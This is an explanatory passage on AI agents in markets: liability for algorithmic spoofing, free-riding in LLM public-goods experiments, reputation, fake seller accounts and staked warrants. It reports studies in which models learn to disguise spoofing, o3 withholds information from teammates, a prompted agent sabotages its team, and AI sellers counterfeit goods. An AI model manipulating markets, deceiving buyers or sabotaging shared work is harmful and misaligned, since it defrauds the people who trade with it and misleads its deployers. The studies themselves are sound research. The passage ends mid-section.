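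Telling a program to "maximise profit" isn't the same as intending to cancel orders. An engineer who gave the program the power to cancel orders probably had honest uses in mind. A firm can be liable for what its employees intended, but that doesn't help if none of them intended to spoof. The program itself can't pay a fine or go to prison. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, call this kind of manipulation unintentional, because it arises only when individual actions come in a particular order. They also find that conditions on Nasdaq allow algorithms to learn it.

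Hall (2026) makes a similar point about scienter, a test designed for human defendants, in *Agentic AI And Securities Law*. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 without human instruction, he asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* whether anything could replace scienter when no person is behind a financial crime.

### Judging by effects

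The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation (2014) already relies less on intent. An order can be manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The regulation specifically mentions algorithmic trading. A trader has a defence if the order had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. The agent with 1,000 shares to sell would probably break this rule even if nobody had planned the cancellations. A separate EU directive requires member states to impose criminal penalties only for serious and intentional manipulation.

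Regulators could measure effects by replaying an agent's strategy in a simulated market. Nandi and colleagues calculate

gain from moving the price = wealth when prices respond to orders − wealth when they don't

The spoofer in the example would score 50, because its fake orders earn nothing if nobody reacts to them. Nandi and colleagues caution that the score isn't a legal test. It also depends on how closely the simulated market resembles the real one.

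A rule based only on effects would sometimes catch the wrong party. If a fabricated post sends a thousand agents into the same share, their orders distort the price even though their owners were the ones fooled. False alarms are another problem. Nandi and colleagues trained a statistical detector that caught all 2,400 evasive episodes they tested, but it also flagged 15% of sessions by a large, honest market maker. If one session in 100 were manipulative, a detector with those rates would raise about 15 false alarms for every real case.

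### Duties on firms

Regulators could instead tell firms how to build and supervise trading agents. Byrd suggests that they recommend or require detectors like his during training. But *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a model that learned to disguise its spoofing as legitimate market making. Exchanges and brokers can also block suspicious orders before they reach the market. In Nandi and colleagues' test, such controls stopped Sonnet from trading with itself but reduced its completed market-making trades by about 15%. Most of the rejected orders broke a limit on how many prices the agent could quote at once, although market makers normally quote several.

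Duties of this kind avoid the question of intent because a regulator only has to show that the firm lacked proper controls. For example, in a 2023 case that ended in a $2.5 million penalty, the SEC alleged that the trading firm Virtu hadn't properly stopped its own traders from seeing confidential information about customers' orders, according to Mondaq's *AI, MNPI, And The SEC*. The same article argues that a firm could be liable for insider trading if its AI system learned from such information, even if no employee ever read it, though the SEC hadn't yet brought a case on that theory.

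The simplest rule would hold the deploying firm liable for whatever its agent does, as a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. The firm chose the agent, can switch it off and keeps the profits. But a heavy penalty would be harsh on a firm that had tested its agent carefully and still missed a strategy nobody had seen before. It would be fairer to make that firm give up the profit from the manipulation, fine firms that neglected their controls, and reserve prison for people who meant to manipulate prices or knowingly let it continue.

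As with an agent that invents rival buyers, intent is easier to prove if the firm has seen the pattern and kept the agent running. But a rule that depends on what firms know gives them a reason not to look, so it would also have to require them to monitor their agents and keep the agents' records.

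## Free-riding: benefiting from what others pay for

A firm that monitors its trading agents and reports a new kind of manipulation protects everyone who trades in that market. Its rivals get the same protection without paying for it, so each firm would prefer to leave the monitoring to the others.

Free-riding means benefiting from something others provide while contributing little or nothing to it. Mancur Olson made it central to the study of groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it because each of them gets the benefit whether or not they help, but bears the full burden of any help they give.

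Suppose 100 people are about to buy the same model of desk chair, and a laboratory test costing 200 dollars would save each of them 10 dollars. The test is worth 1,000 dollars to the group, but no single buyer will pay 200 dollars to save 10. Olson noticed that a group member with a large enough stake may pay for the whole thing. A firm whose shopping agent serves 30 of the buyers would save its customers 300 dollars, so the test is worth commissioning even if nobody else contributes. The other 70 buyers then get the result free.

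Free-riding differs from three things that resemble it:

- Shirking under a contract means doing less than the customer paid for. A repairer who skips half the job breaks a promise, whereas the 70 buyers never promised anything.
- Overuse of a shared resource means taking too much of something that runs out. If thousands of agents query a small shop's website at once, it slows down for everyone. A test result doesn't wear out however many buyers read it, but somebody has to pay for the test.
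- A harmless spillover is a benefit that the producer would have supplied anyway. People who walk home by the light of a shop window don't pay for it, but the shop wouldn't install more lamps if they did.

Free-riding does damage when the missing contributions mean that less of the good gets made.

### The public goods game

Economists study the problem with a simple game. Each of *N* players receives *e* tokens and puts some of them, *c*, into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by *α* and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. A player ends up with

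payoff = (*e* − *c*) + *α* × (sum of all contributions) / *N*

With seven players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6:

- If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 1.6 × 140 / 7 = 32.
- If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20.
- If six contribute everything and one contributes nothing, each share of the pool is 1.6 × 120 / 7 = 27.4. The six get 27.4 each, and the free-rider gets 20 + 27.4 = 47.4.

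Each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens, split equally among the 7 players, so the contributor gets back only 1.6 / 7 = 0.23. A player therefore loses by contributing, whatever the others do, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. With 100 players and the same multiplier, the contributor would get back less than 0.02 of a token.

People don't play this equilibrium, at least at first. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) summarises laboratory experiments in which people contributed 40% to 60% of their tokens in early rounds and less later.

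### Public goods inside a market

Accurate prices are a public good. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that nobody would pay for research if prices already revealed its results. Suppose a trader spends 100 dollars to find out that a 10-dollar share is really worth 13. If the price jumps to 13 as soon as the trader tries to buy, the trader earns nothing from the research, and everyone else learns the share's value from the price for free. Without research, prices would have no results to reveal, so they have to stay wrong long enough for researchers to earn back their costs.

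Agents that compare many sellers keep prices down for agents that don't. The models in Microsoft's simulated market tended to take the first proposal they received. An agent that does this gets a reasonable price only while enough other agents compare sellers.

Checking a seller also helps people who didn't do the checking. If Ruth's agent spends a month establishing that a reseller of AI models serves cheap substitutes, every other customer could use the result. Ruth can review Karl's chair only after she has bought it, so her review mostly helps later buyers, by warning them and by giving Karl a reason to behave. Pursuing him over the 11 dollars he gained by inventing a rival buyer would cost her more than that, though it might stop him from doing it again. With an AI agent, writing a review or a complaint takes almost no effort, which should reduce free-riding, although Ruth still has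 to tell her agent that the seat sinks.

Shopping agents may also weaken the supply of the free content they read. Suppose a review site spends 500 dollars testing chairs and earns 1 cent in advertising from each human visit. With 60,000 visits it earns 600 dollars, so the test pays for itself. If agents take over half of those visits and advertisers pay nothing for them, the site earns 300 dollars and stops testing, leaving the agents with nothing to read. The site could charge agents or shut them out, but buyers who didn't pay would lose the information, even though showing it to them costs almost nothing.

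Free-riding also occurs in joint work. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) describes a member of a six-person team who could spend 5 extra hours on a task and save the team 12. The member's share of the saving is only 2 hours, so a selfish member doesn't do the extra work, and the team loses 7 hours. Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that a team that can see only the joint result can't fix this just by dividing its earnings differently. To have the right incentive, each of the six would need to receive the whole gain from its own extra work, but the team can't pay out the same gain six times.

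Holmström's solution brings in an outsider. Suppose Ruth hires six agents and pays them the full fee if their joint work meets a target, and nothing otherwise. An agent whose slacking makes the team miss the target then loses its whole share of the fee, instead of bearing only a sixth of the damage. But Ruth saves money when the team narrowly misses, so the agents have to trust her to judge the work honestly.

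### Seven agents and a common pool

Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had language models play the seven-player game above for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chose between two groups, only one of which allowed its members to punish and reward each other. The agents then decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to their group's pool, which was divided among that group's members.

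Members of the sanctioning group then saw what the others had contributed and could spend up to 20 further tokens on sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. Including these 20 tokens, each agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody did. The agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

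In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The human figures come from the 2006 experiment that the game is based on, by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach.

| Player | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose sanctioning group | Earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 93% by the end | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
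| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

The first four rows are models that answer directly, and the other five are reasoning models. Each direct model contributed more than any reasoning model. Contributions by o1-mini fell towards zero over the rounds. Its explanation for one zero contribution was that, without sanctions, contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

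However, the o3-mini results don't fit the idea that reasoning causes free-riding. When Piedrahita and colleagues raised the model's reasoning effort, it contributed more. At medium effort it never free-rode, and at high effort it made large contributions (15 tokens or more) 66% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. It still earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Contributions of that size should yield about 47.5 tokens a round before sanctions, so punishment must have destroyed about 10 of them.

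o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini had only one run each, while the others had five. Piedrahita and colleagues also varied the game's parameters and wording for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, and found much the same behaviour. The comparison with people is loose because some of the human figures cover the whole experiment and others only its final rounds.

### Who pays for punishment

Punishing a free-rider is itself a contribution to the group. In the seven-player game, an agent gains 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20 tokens while the others contribute. Removing more than that gain requires six punishment tokens, which take 18 tokens from the free-rider. If the free-rider contributes fully in the next round, each of the other six agents gains 4.6 tokens. An agent that paid for all the punishment is still 1.4 tokens behind after that round, while the five that didn't punish are each 4.6 ahead.

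Second-order free-riding means leaving the cost of punishment to others. An agent can do this while contributing generously to the pool. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026), which compares rules meant to sustain cooperation, gives players that always cooperate as an example, because they never punish anyone.

In the experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues, people gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. Every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. A reward moves a token from one agent to another and leaves the group's total unchanged, while each token spent on punishment reduces that total by four. The agent giving a reward still loses a token, so agents can also free-ride by leaving the rewarding to others.

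Some models will give up their own points to punish another player. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) told models that one player had taken points from another, and let them spend 6 of their own 100 points to remove 30 from the player who took them. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 59. But when a partner had failed to share with GPT-4o itself, it punished the partner only 13 times in 100. In the DeepSeek and Claude families, reasoning made models more willing to punish in some games and less willing in others.

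A marketplace can avoid the problem by paying for enforcement out of its fees. Ruth then pays a few cents on every purchase and doesn't have to pursue Karl herself.

### Does reasoning make models less generous?

Li and Shirado also tested contributions directly, in a one-round game with four players. Each player had 100 points and either kept them all or put them all into a pool, which was doubled and split equally among the four. Each contributed point therefore returned half a point to the player who gave it. The table shows how many times in 100 trials each model contributed.

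| Company | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96 (GPT-4o) | 20 (o1) |
| Google | 100 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 2 (its Thinking version) |
| DeepSeek | 23 (V3) | 0 (R1) |
| Anthropic | 99 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 93 (with extended thinking) |

Asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning in 15 steps had a similar effect, reducing its contribution rate from 96% to 33%. In one of these trials, the last step it listed was to ensure its self-interest.

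In ten-round games, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, and groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

The exceptions in the table are large. Claude barely changed, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely contributed even without reasoning, though it never free-rode in the experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues compared far more models, testing 41 open ones in six games. On average, the versions with reasoning came at least as close to the best outcome for the group as the versions without it.

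The models in the two 2025 studies are now old. Tewolde and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four one-round games: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. Every model except GPT-4o nearly always chose the selfish option, and Gemini 3 Flash did so whether its reasoning was on or off. The large gap between reasoning and other models in the 2025 studies had largely disappeared, because newer models without reasoning had also stopped cooperating.

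### Rules that restored cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in several ways:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and can see what happened in the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players meet new partners each round and can see the partners' past choices. A fuller version also shows how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.
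- Mediation: players can let a third party choose for them, following a plan that everyone has seen. The plan might be to cooperate if everyone delegates and to defect otherwise.
- Contracts: players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A contract could discourage free-riding in the seven-player game from earlier without relying on any agent to volunteer to punish it. If any agent that contributed nothing had to pay 18 tokens, divided equally among the other six, a lone free-rider would end up with 47.4 − 18 = 29.4 tokens, less than the 32 it gets by contributing.

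The agents themselves proposed the contracts and the mediators' plans, and voted on which one to use. In the table below, a score of 0 means that everyone earned as much as they would if all defected, and 1 as much as if all cooperated fully. The last column shows the score after a simulation in which successful models gradually replace unsuccessful ones.

| Rules | All models equally common | After selection |
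|---|---|---|
| One round, nothing added | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Universal defection is an equilibrium under all of these rules, and full cooperation can be one too, so theory alone couldn't have predicted the ranking. Contracts leave the models the least to work out. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. Reputation did poorly partly because the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

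Contracts worked well in an experiment where payments were automatic. In a market, somebody has to check who contributed and collect the money, and each participant would rather leave that work to others. Contracts also work for any group, including one that shouldn't cooperate. For example, sellers' agents could use them to punish any agent in the group that cuts its price.

### A payoff table without a goal

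These results may not show what the models are like. A public goods game looks like a textbook exercise, and the textbook answer for a selfish player is to contribute nothing. A model that gives this answer may be treating the game as an exercise to solve, so its choice is little evidence of whether it would leave its share of the work to others.

The prompts give the objection some support. Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any goal, but they showed each agent its total earnings and rank, and asked it to "reason deeply about the best strategy". An agent could reasonably conclude that it was supposed to maximise its score. Tewolde and colleagues explicitly told every model to maximise its own points, so their results show how models pursue a selfish goal but can't show that the models are selfish by default.

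Giving a model a goal seems to affect how often it free-rides. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's game, which stated no goal, but free-rode about 80% of the time in Tewolde and colleagues' three-player game, which did. In both games, each contributed point returned half a point to the contributor. The difference can't all be attributed to the goal, because Tewolde and colleagues also made GPT-4o reason step by step, which alone had made it much less generous in Li and Shirado's test.

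*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the goal with newer models. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, a disaster may wipe out everyone's savings, with a probability stated in the prompt. When that probability is zero, contributions protect nobody and are lost. The table shows how much the average agent contributed in that case.

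| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, own payoff stated as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Four of the five models gave away about half their money or more even though this benefited no one, so generosity doesn't explain it. Three of them stopped almost entirely or for the most part once the prompt stated that only their own payoff mattered. The objection therefore applies to cooperative results as well as selfish ones. GPT-4o may have reached 96% out of a habit of choosing whatever looks like the fair share, with no more concern for the other players than o1 had.

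Stating the goal didn't always make the models free-ride. When the risk of disaster was 90%, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna still contributed about 20 each, which is a fair share of the target and a sensible choice for a selfish player whose savings depend on meeting it. Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the goal, so other wordings might have had different effects.

Most of the models also gave less when grouped with a generous partner, even without a stated goal. In a group with five copies of Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units instead of its usual 20. Claude and Gemini gave less too, but mainly because they stopped once the group had reached its target. Further payments would have been wasted, so it would be harsh to call this free-riding.

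The objection matters less for markets than for psychology. Ruth gives her agent a goal rather than only a payoff table. She tells it to find her a good chair at a low price, which is close to the instruction that Tewolde and colleagues used. It's therefore reasonable to expect that her agent, even without a bad disposition, will use other people's reviews and never pay for a test unless she or the marketplace asks it to.

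Competition among agents could reduce free-riding or increase it. Selection helped cooperation under the repetition, mediation and contract rules above. But when Huynh and colleagues simulated selection within a single group of six at 90% risk, it favoured the model that gave the least relative to its groupmates, and groups reached the target in 47% of games instead of 76%.

### Teams with work to do

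Agents' behaviour in games may not carry over to real tasks, which don't come with a table of payoffs. Kumar and colleagues had teams of agents analyse artificial datasets and write scientific reports within a shared budget. They also had the models play a game in which every player's payoff depends on the lowest effort any player makes. Models that put more effort into the game also wrote more accurate reports, even when the researchers controlled for other factors. This correlation doesn't show that low effort caused the worse reports.

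In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether AI agents help each other when the helper loses nothing by it. Ten copies of a model needed pieces of information from each other to complete tasks, and were instructed to cooperate and maximise the whole group's revenue. Compared with a program that always helped, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks, o3-mini 50% and o3 only 17%.

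To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work. When software made all the requests and o3 only answered them, it reached 15%. They conclude that o3 and some other models withheld information. This isn't free-riding in the strict sense, because an agent saves nothing by withholding information. It's also unclear how much of the failure was due to unwillingness. Without automation, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, but its group's output fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. The number of requests may have been part of the problem. A small payment for sharing improved the results of models that had withheld information.

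Training can produce something closer to Holmström's slacking team member. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines a system in which one agent plans how to solve a problem and a second carries out the steps. After joint training, the second agent contributed much less than before, although nobody had given it a payoff table or told it to save effort. It often wrote nothing at intermediate steps and left the work to the planner, and this led to wrong answers.

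Watching for slackers can itself reduce a team's output. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had teams of four copies of GPT-5.4-mini cook soup in a video game. In some teams, a hidden prompt made one member break its promises, take over other members' jobs or put ingredients in inconvenient places. In at least 88% of these games, the others eventually named the bad member. Asking agents to identify the troublemaker helped in the hardest case, the misplaced ingredients, but the same request cut the output of teams with no bad member by 37.5%.

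Many of the successful corrections involved no punishment. When one member kept breaking its promises, teammates offered to change their own plans in 48% of the messages meant to fix the problem, often to cover for that member. This was sensible because the prompt dictated the member's behaviour, so complaints could not change it. If an agent were slacking off to save effort, covering for it would maintain output but also give it a reason to keep slacking.

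## Reputation, false identities and staked guarantees

Unlike the cooks in the last experiment, who were stuck with their bad teammate, a buyer can usually go to another seller. But to know which sellers to avoid, the buyer needs some idea of how they treated earlier customers. A reputation system provides this through a record of past conduct, such as a count of good and bad ratings. The record also gives sellers a reason to behave well, unless they can easily start again under another name.

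### When honesty pays

Suppose a shop sells an item for 8 dollars. A good one costs the shop 4 dollars, and a poor one that looks the same in the listing costs it 2. The shop earns 4 dollars on an honest sale and 6 if it cheats by sending the poor one. After one cheat, everyone sees the bad rating and nobody buys from the shop again.

The discount factor, *δ*, is what a dollar from the next sale is worth to the shop today. It is below 1 because the money comes later and because the next sale may never happen. A shop that stays honest earns

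4 + 4*δ* + 4*δ*² + … = 4 / (1 − *δ*)

while a cheat earns 6 once and then nothing. Honesty pays if

4 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 6, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/3

So even a shop that thinks it has only a 50% chance of another sale should stay honest. In general, *δ* must be at least 1 minus the honest margin divided by the cheating margin. Reputation therefore works better when honest sales are profitable. If competition cut the price to 5 dollars, the margins would be 1 and 3, and *δ* would have to be at least 2/3. Karl has only one chair to sell, so his *δ* is zero and the threat of a bad rating gives him no reason to be honest.

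The condition is much harder to meet for an agent that handles other people's money. If it keeps 2% of each payment as its fee but could steal the whole payment, *δ* must be at least 0.98. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds its model around this problem. A good reputation is worth protecting because it brings in business, but the extra business also gives the agent more money to steal.

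### Last sales, late ratings and new accounts

The result holds only if another sale is always possible. If the shop knows that its tenth sale will be its last, it loses no future business by cheating on it. Buyers who understand this won't buy the tenth item, so the ninth sale becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it. In theory, the shop then has no incentive to be honest in any sale, including the first.

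Real sellers don't follow this logic fully, but some eBay sellers show signs of it. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving the site than their average over their time there. Some may have cheated because they were about to leave, but others may have left because of the bad ratings, since sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave.

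On average, a seller's weekly sales grew by 5% before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and had much less effect, so a seller who already has a negative rating has less reason to be careful.

Delayed ratings also weaken the incentive. If the shop can make *n* sales before the first bad rating appears, it can cheat on all of them, and honesty pays only if

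*δ*ⁿ ≥ 1/3

With ten sales, *δ* must be at least 0.90, and with 100 it must be at least 0.99. An AI agent could easily close 100 sales before the first parcel arrives. A shop that sells this quickly also has a *δ* close to 1, because its next sale is only minutes away, so speed alone needn't make cheating more tempting. But if the shop does cheat, more buyers lose money before anyone can warn them.

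A free new account does the most harm. If buyers treat the new account like any other, the shop can cheat every time and earn 6 per sale instead of 4, so honesty never pays, whatever *δ* is. Suppose instead that a new account costs *F* dollars. Cheating then gains the shop 2 dollars today but costs it *F* before its next sale, so it stays honest if

*δF* ≥ 2

With a *δ* of 0.9, a new account has to cost at least 2.22 dollars.

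### What newcomers pay

Bad treatment of newcomers can discourage participants from opening new accounts, as a fee would. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines this in a model where randomly paired players can cooperate or take advantage of each other, and new players replace some of the existing ones every round. When nobody can change identity, the players can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who misbehaved in the previous round.

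When new identities are free, players can discourage cheating by letting established players take advantage of newcomers, who accept this as a condition of joining. Anyone who cheats and comes back under a new name has to go through it again. This convention is sturdier than threatening to stop cooperating altogether after any offence, because under that threat a single malicious player or a mistaken keypress would ruin the game for everyone.

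Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than this one. If a fraction *α* of players leaves each round, the share of the gains from cooperation that they lose is

*α* / (2 − *α*)

which is about 5% when a tenth of the players leave each round. Honest newcomers bear most of that cost. On eBay, for example, a new seller may have to accept lower prices.

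An entry fee avoids this waste, because whoever collects the fee gains what the newcomer loses. But a single fee is hard to set when some players are rich and others are poor. Suppose a dollar matters 100 times as much to poor players as to rich ones, and players stay for ten rounds on average. To deter the rich from cheating, the fee has to exceed 100 dollars, but a poor player expects to gain the equivalent of only 10 dollars from the whole game, so the poor stay out.

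### One party with many accounts

A participant can also benefit from running several accounts at once. John Douceur named this the Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. His paper *The Sybil Attack* (2002) argued that a network can't prevent it in practice without a central authority to vouch for identities. Participants can require proof of some resource, such as computing power, for each account, but someone with 50 times the usual amount can then run 50 accounts.

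A bidder can use false identities to cheat an auction even when nobody looks at ratings. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara, 2004) analyses this in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which extends the second-price rule to several items. The auction gives the items to the bidders who together bid the most, and each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces what the other bidders get.

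Suppose two matching chairs are for sale. A café bids 10 dollars for the pair and has no use for just one. Ruth values the pair at 8. If she bids honestly, the café wins and pays 8, because Ruth would have gained 8 if the café had not bid.

Ruth's agent instead enters as two bidders, each bidding 10 for one chair. Together they bid 20, so they beat the café. To find what the first account pays, compare what the others get with and without it:

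- Without the first account, the others would get 10, either from the café's bid or from the second account's.
- With it, the second account still gets a chair it claims to value at 10.

Neither account appears to make the other bidders worse off, so neither pays anything. Ruth gets both chairs for free even though the café values them more, and the seller loses 8 dollars in revenue.

The trick is risky. If a stranger also bids 9 dollars for a single chair, each of Ruth's accounts still wins but pays 9 dollars, so she pays 18 dollars for chairs worth 8 dollars to her. The trick also doesn't work in a second-price auction for one item, where a second bid from the same person can only raise the price she pays. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for combinations of items can both rule out profitable false-name bids and always give the items to the people who value them most.

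### Nine sellers who are really one

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested whether AI buyers can spot a group of false sellers. Twelve seller accounts offered used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds, and one dishonest dealer ran 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the accounts. The dealer sold only cars in poor condition, worth $5,000 each, but described them as better, using a different writing style for each account. A buyer who paid $30,000 for one described as "good" lost $25,000.

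Each seller's rating was the share of positive votes among its last ten. New accounts started at 0.8. When an account's rating fell below 0.3, the dealer closed it and opened another. In each round, a buyer saw up to five listings with their sellers' ratings and could buy one car or none.

The dealer took less than 5% of all revenue with three false accounts and between 10% and 17% with nine, depending on the buyers' model, although those nine were three-quarters of all accounts. The buyers therefore rejected most of the bad cars, but they also became warier of everyone, and bids fell from about ten per round to six.

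The ratings contained more information than the buyers used. Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings, while the false accounts averaged between 0.4 and 0.5. A buyer who refused every seller rated below 0.9 would have avoided both worn-out and fresh false accounts. But if all buyers followed this rule, no newcomer could make a first sale, which is a harsh version of Friedman and Resnick's dues.

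Karten and colleagues then gave the buyers a "guardian" prompt, which listed normal prices for each level of quality and warned that some sellers misrepresent their cars. In the test with six false accounts and Gemini 3 Flash as the buyers' model, the prompt cut the dealer's share of revenue by about 30% without reducing trade much. Buyers went from a large average loss to nearly breaking even.

The researchers also trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, with rewards for recognising false sellers and making good purchases. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, a small gain given that the rate ranged from 87% to 95% during training, although the number of false accounts also rose from three to about seven. The model bought from false sellers 11% of the time, but it bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time, so part of its success may come from buying little. It ranks first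 of 20 models on the paper's overall score, but that score also includes a separate test about price wars.

The main experiment had only three runs per setting. It also can't show whether an AI agent would come up with this fraud on its own, because the researchers designed the dealer to commit it.

### Staking money on a claim

Ratings punish a cheat only by reducing its future business. A warrant is money that a seller stakes on a claim and forfeits if the claim is shown to be false. It can deter cheating even when the seller has no future business to lose.

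Take the shop that earns 4 honestly and 6 by cheating, and suppose it stakes 8 dollars on its claim that the item is good. A cheat who gets caught ends up with

6 − 8 = −2

If buyers challenge false claims with probability *p*, a cheating seller expects to earn 6 − 8*p*. This is less than an honest seller's 4 when *p* is above 1/4. That threshold is the money saved by supplying the poor item (2) divided by the stake (8). It doesn't depend on the selling price, so a price war that weakens reputation doesn't weaken the warrant.

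The calculation compares one good item with one poor one, but a shop with 18 dollars to spend on stock can buy four good items or nine poor ones. Cheating on all nine would earn 9 × (6 − 8*p*), against 16 for selling four good ones, so honesty is more profitable only if *p* is above about 0.53.

Buyers also need a reason to challenge. If a challenge costs 1 dollar and a successful one pays the buyer the 8-dollar stake, a buyer who knows that the item is poor gains 7 dollars. A buyer who is unsure profits on average from challenging if the chance of having been cheated is above one in eight. The judge must also reject at least seven in eight false challenges, or dishonest buyers can profit from making them.

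A warrant is of little use for claims that nobody can check cheaply, such as a repairer's claim that a part needed replacing. Warrants also tie up money, which favours large sellers. A shop that sells 1,000 items a month and has to leave each stake in place for a month needs 8,000 dollars for stakes alone. Gatta and colleagues find that a stake can reduce the temptation to cheat but also make honest business more expensive, which may affect how much effort the seller puts into its service. Somebody also has to judge the challenges. Friedman and Resnick noted that a similar bond for newcomers, unlike an entry fee, needs a central authority to decide who misbehaved.

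### Warrants in a simulated market

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market called TruthMarketTwin with these costs, prices and stakes. A good item is worth 12 to a buyer and a poor one 4, so a buyer who is sold a poor item as a good one loses 4. Sellers can also offer poor items honestly for 3. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all using GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. The platform fixes the prices, and sellers decide what to make, how to describe it and whether to attach a warrant. They can also re-enter the market to replace a bad record with a clean one.

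The table shows averages over five runs.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Poor items sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit ($) | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain ($) | 776 | 1,485 |

Counterfeit sales, in which poor items were sold as good, fell from about 13% to 3% of all sales. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with human buyers in which warrants also reduced cheating by AI sellers.

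It is less clear why cheating fell. Buyers had so much money that they bought every item on offer, whatever its seller's rating, so ratings alone could not reduce a dishonest seller's sales. GPT-4o was much more honest than its incentives required. Each round, a seller who wanted only profit would have made nine poor items, sold them all as good ones and earned 54 dollars. Ten such sellers would have earned 5,400 dollars per run instead of 1,234.

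The warrants may not have punished anyone either. Sellers didn't have to attach one, and since buyers bought everything, a cheat could leave it off. The totals in the table add up exactly if every counterfeit earned its seller the full 6 dollars and cost its buyer 4, with no stake forfeited. The difference may instead come from the instructions, which described the penalties for misleading claims to sellers in the warrant market. Reading this may have been enough to make GPT-4o more honest, but a real seller would eventually notice that nobody ever lost a stake.

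The case for warrants would be stronger if buyers refused to pay 8 dollars for an item without one. An appendix to the study shows that this can be an equilibrium, in which honest sellers attach warrants to good items because a true claim costs them nothing, while cheats either lose their stake or find no buyer.

### The price-war test

Lei and colleagues also opened a channel for messages between sellers and used it to put them under financial pressure. This table gives the average number of counterfeit sales per run:

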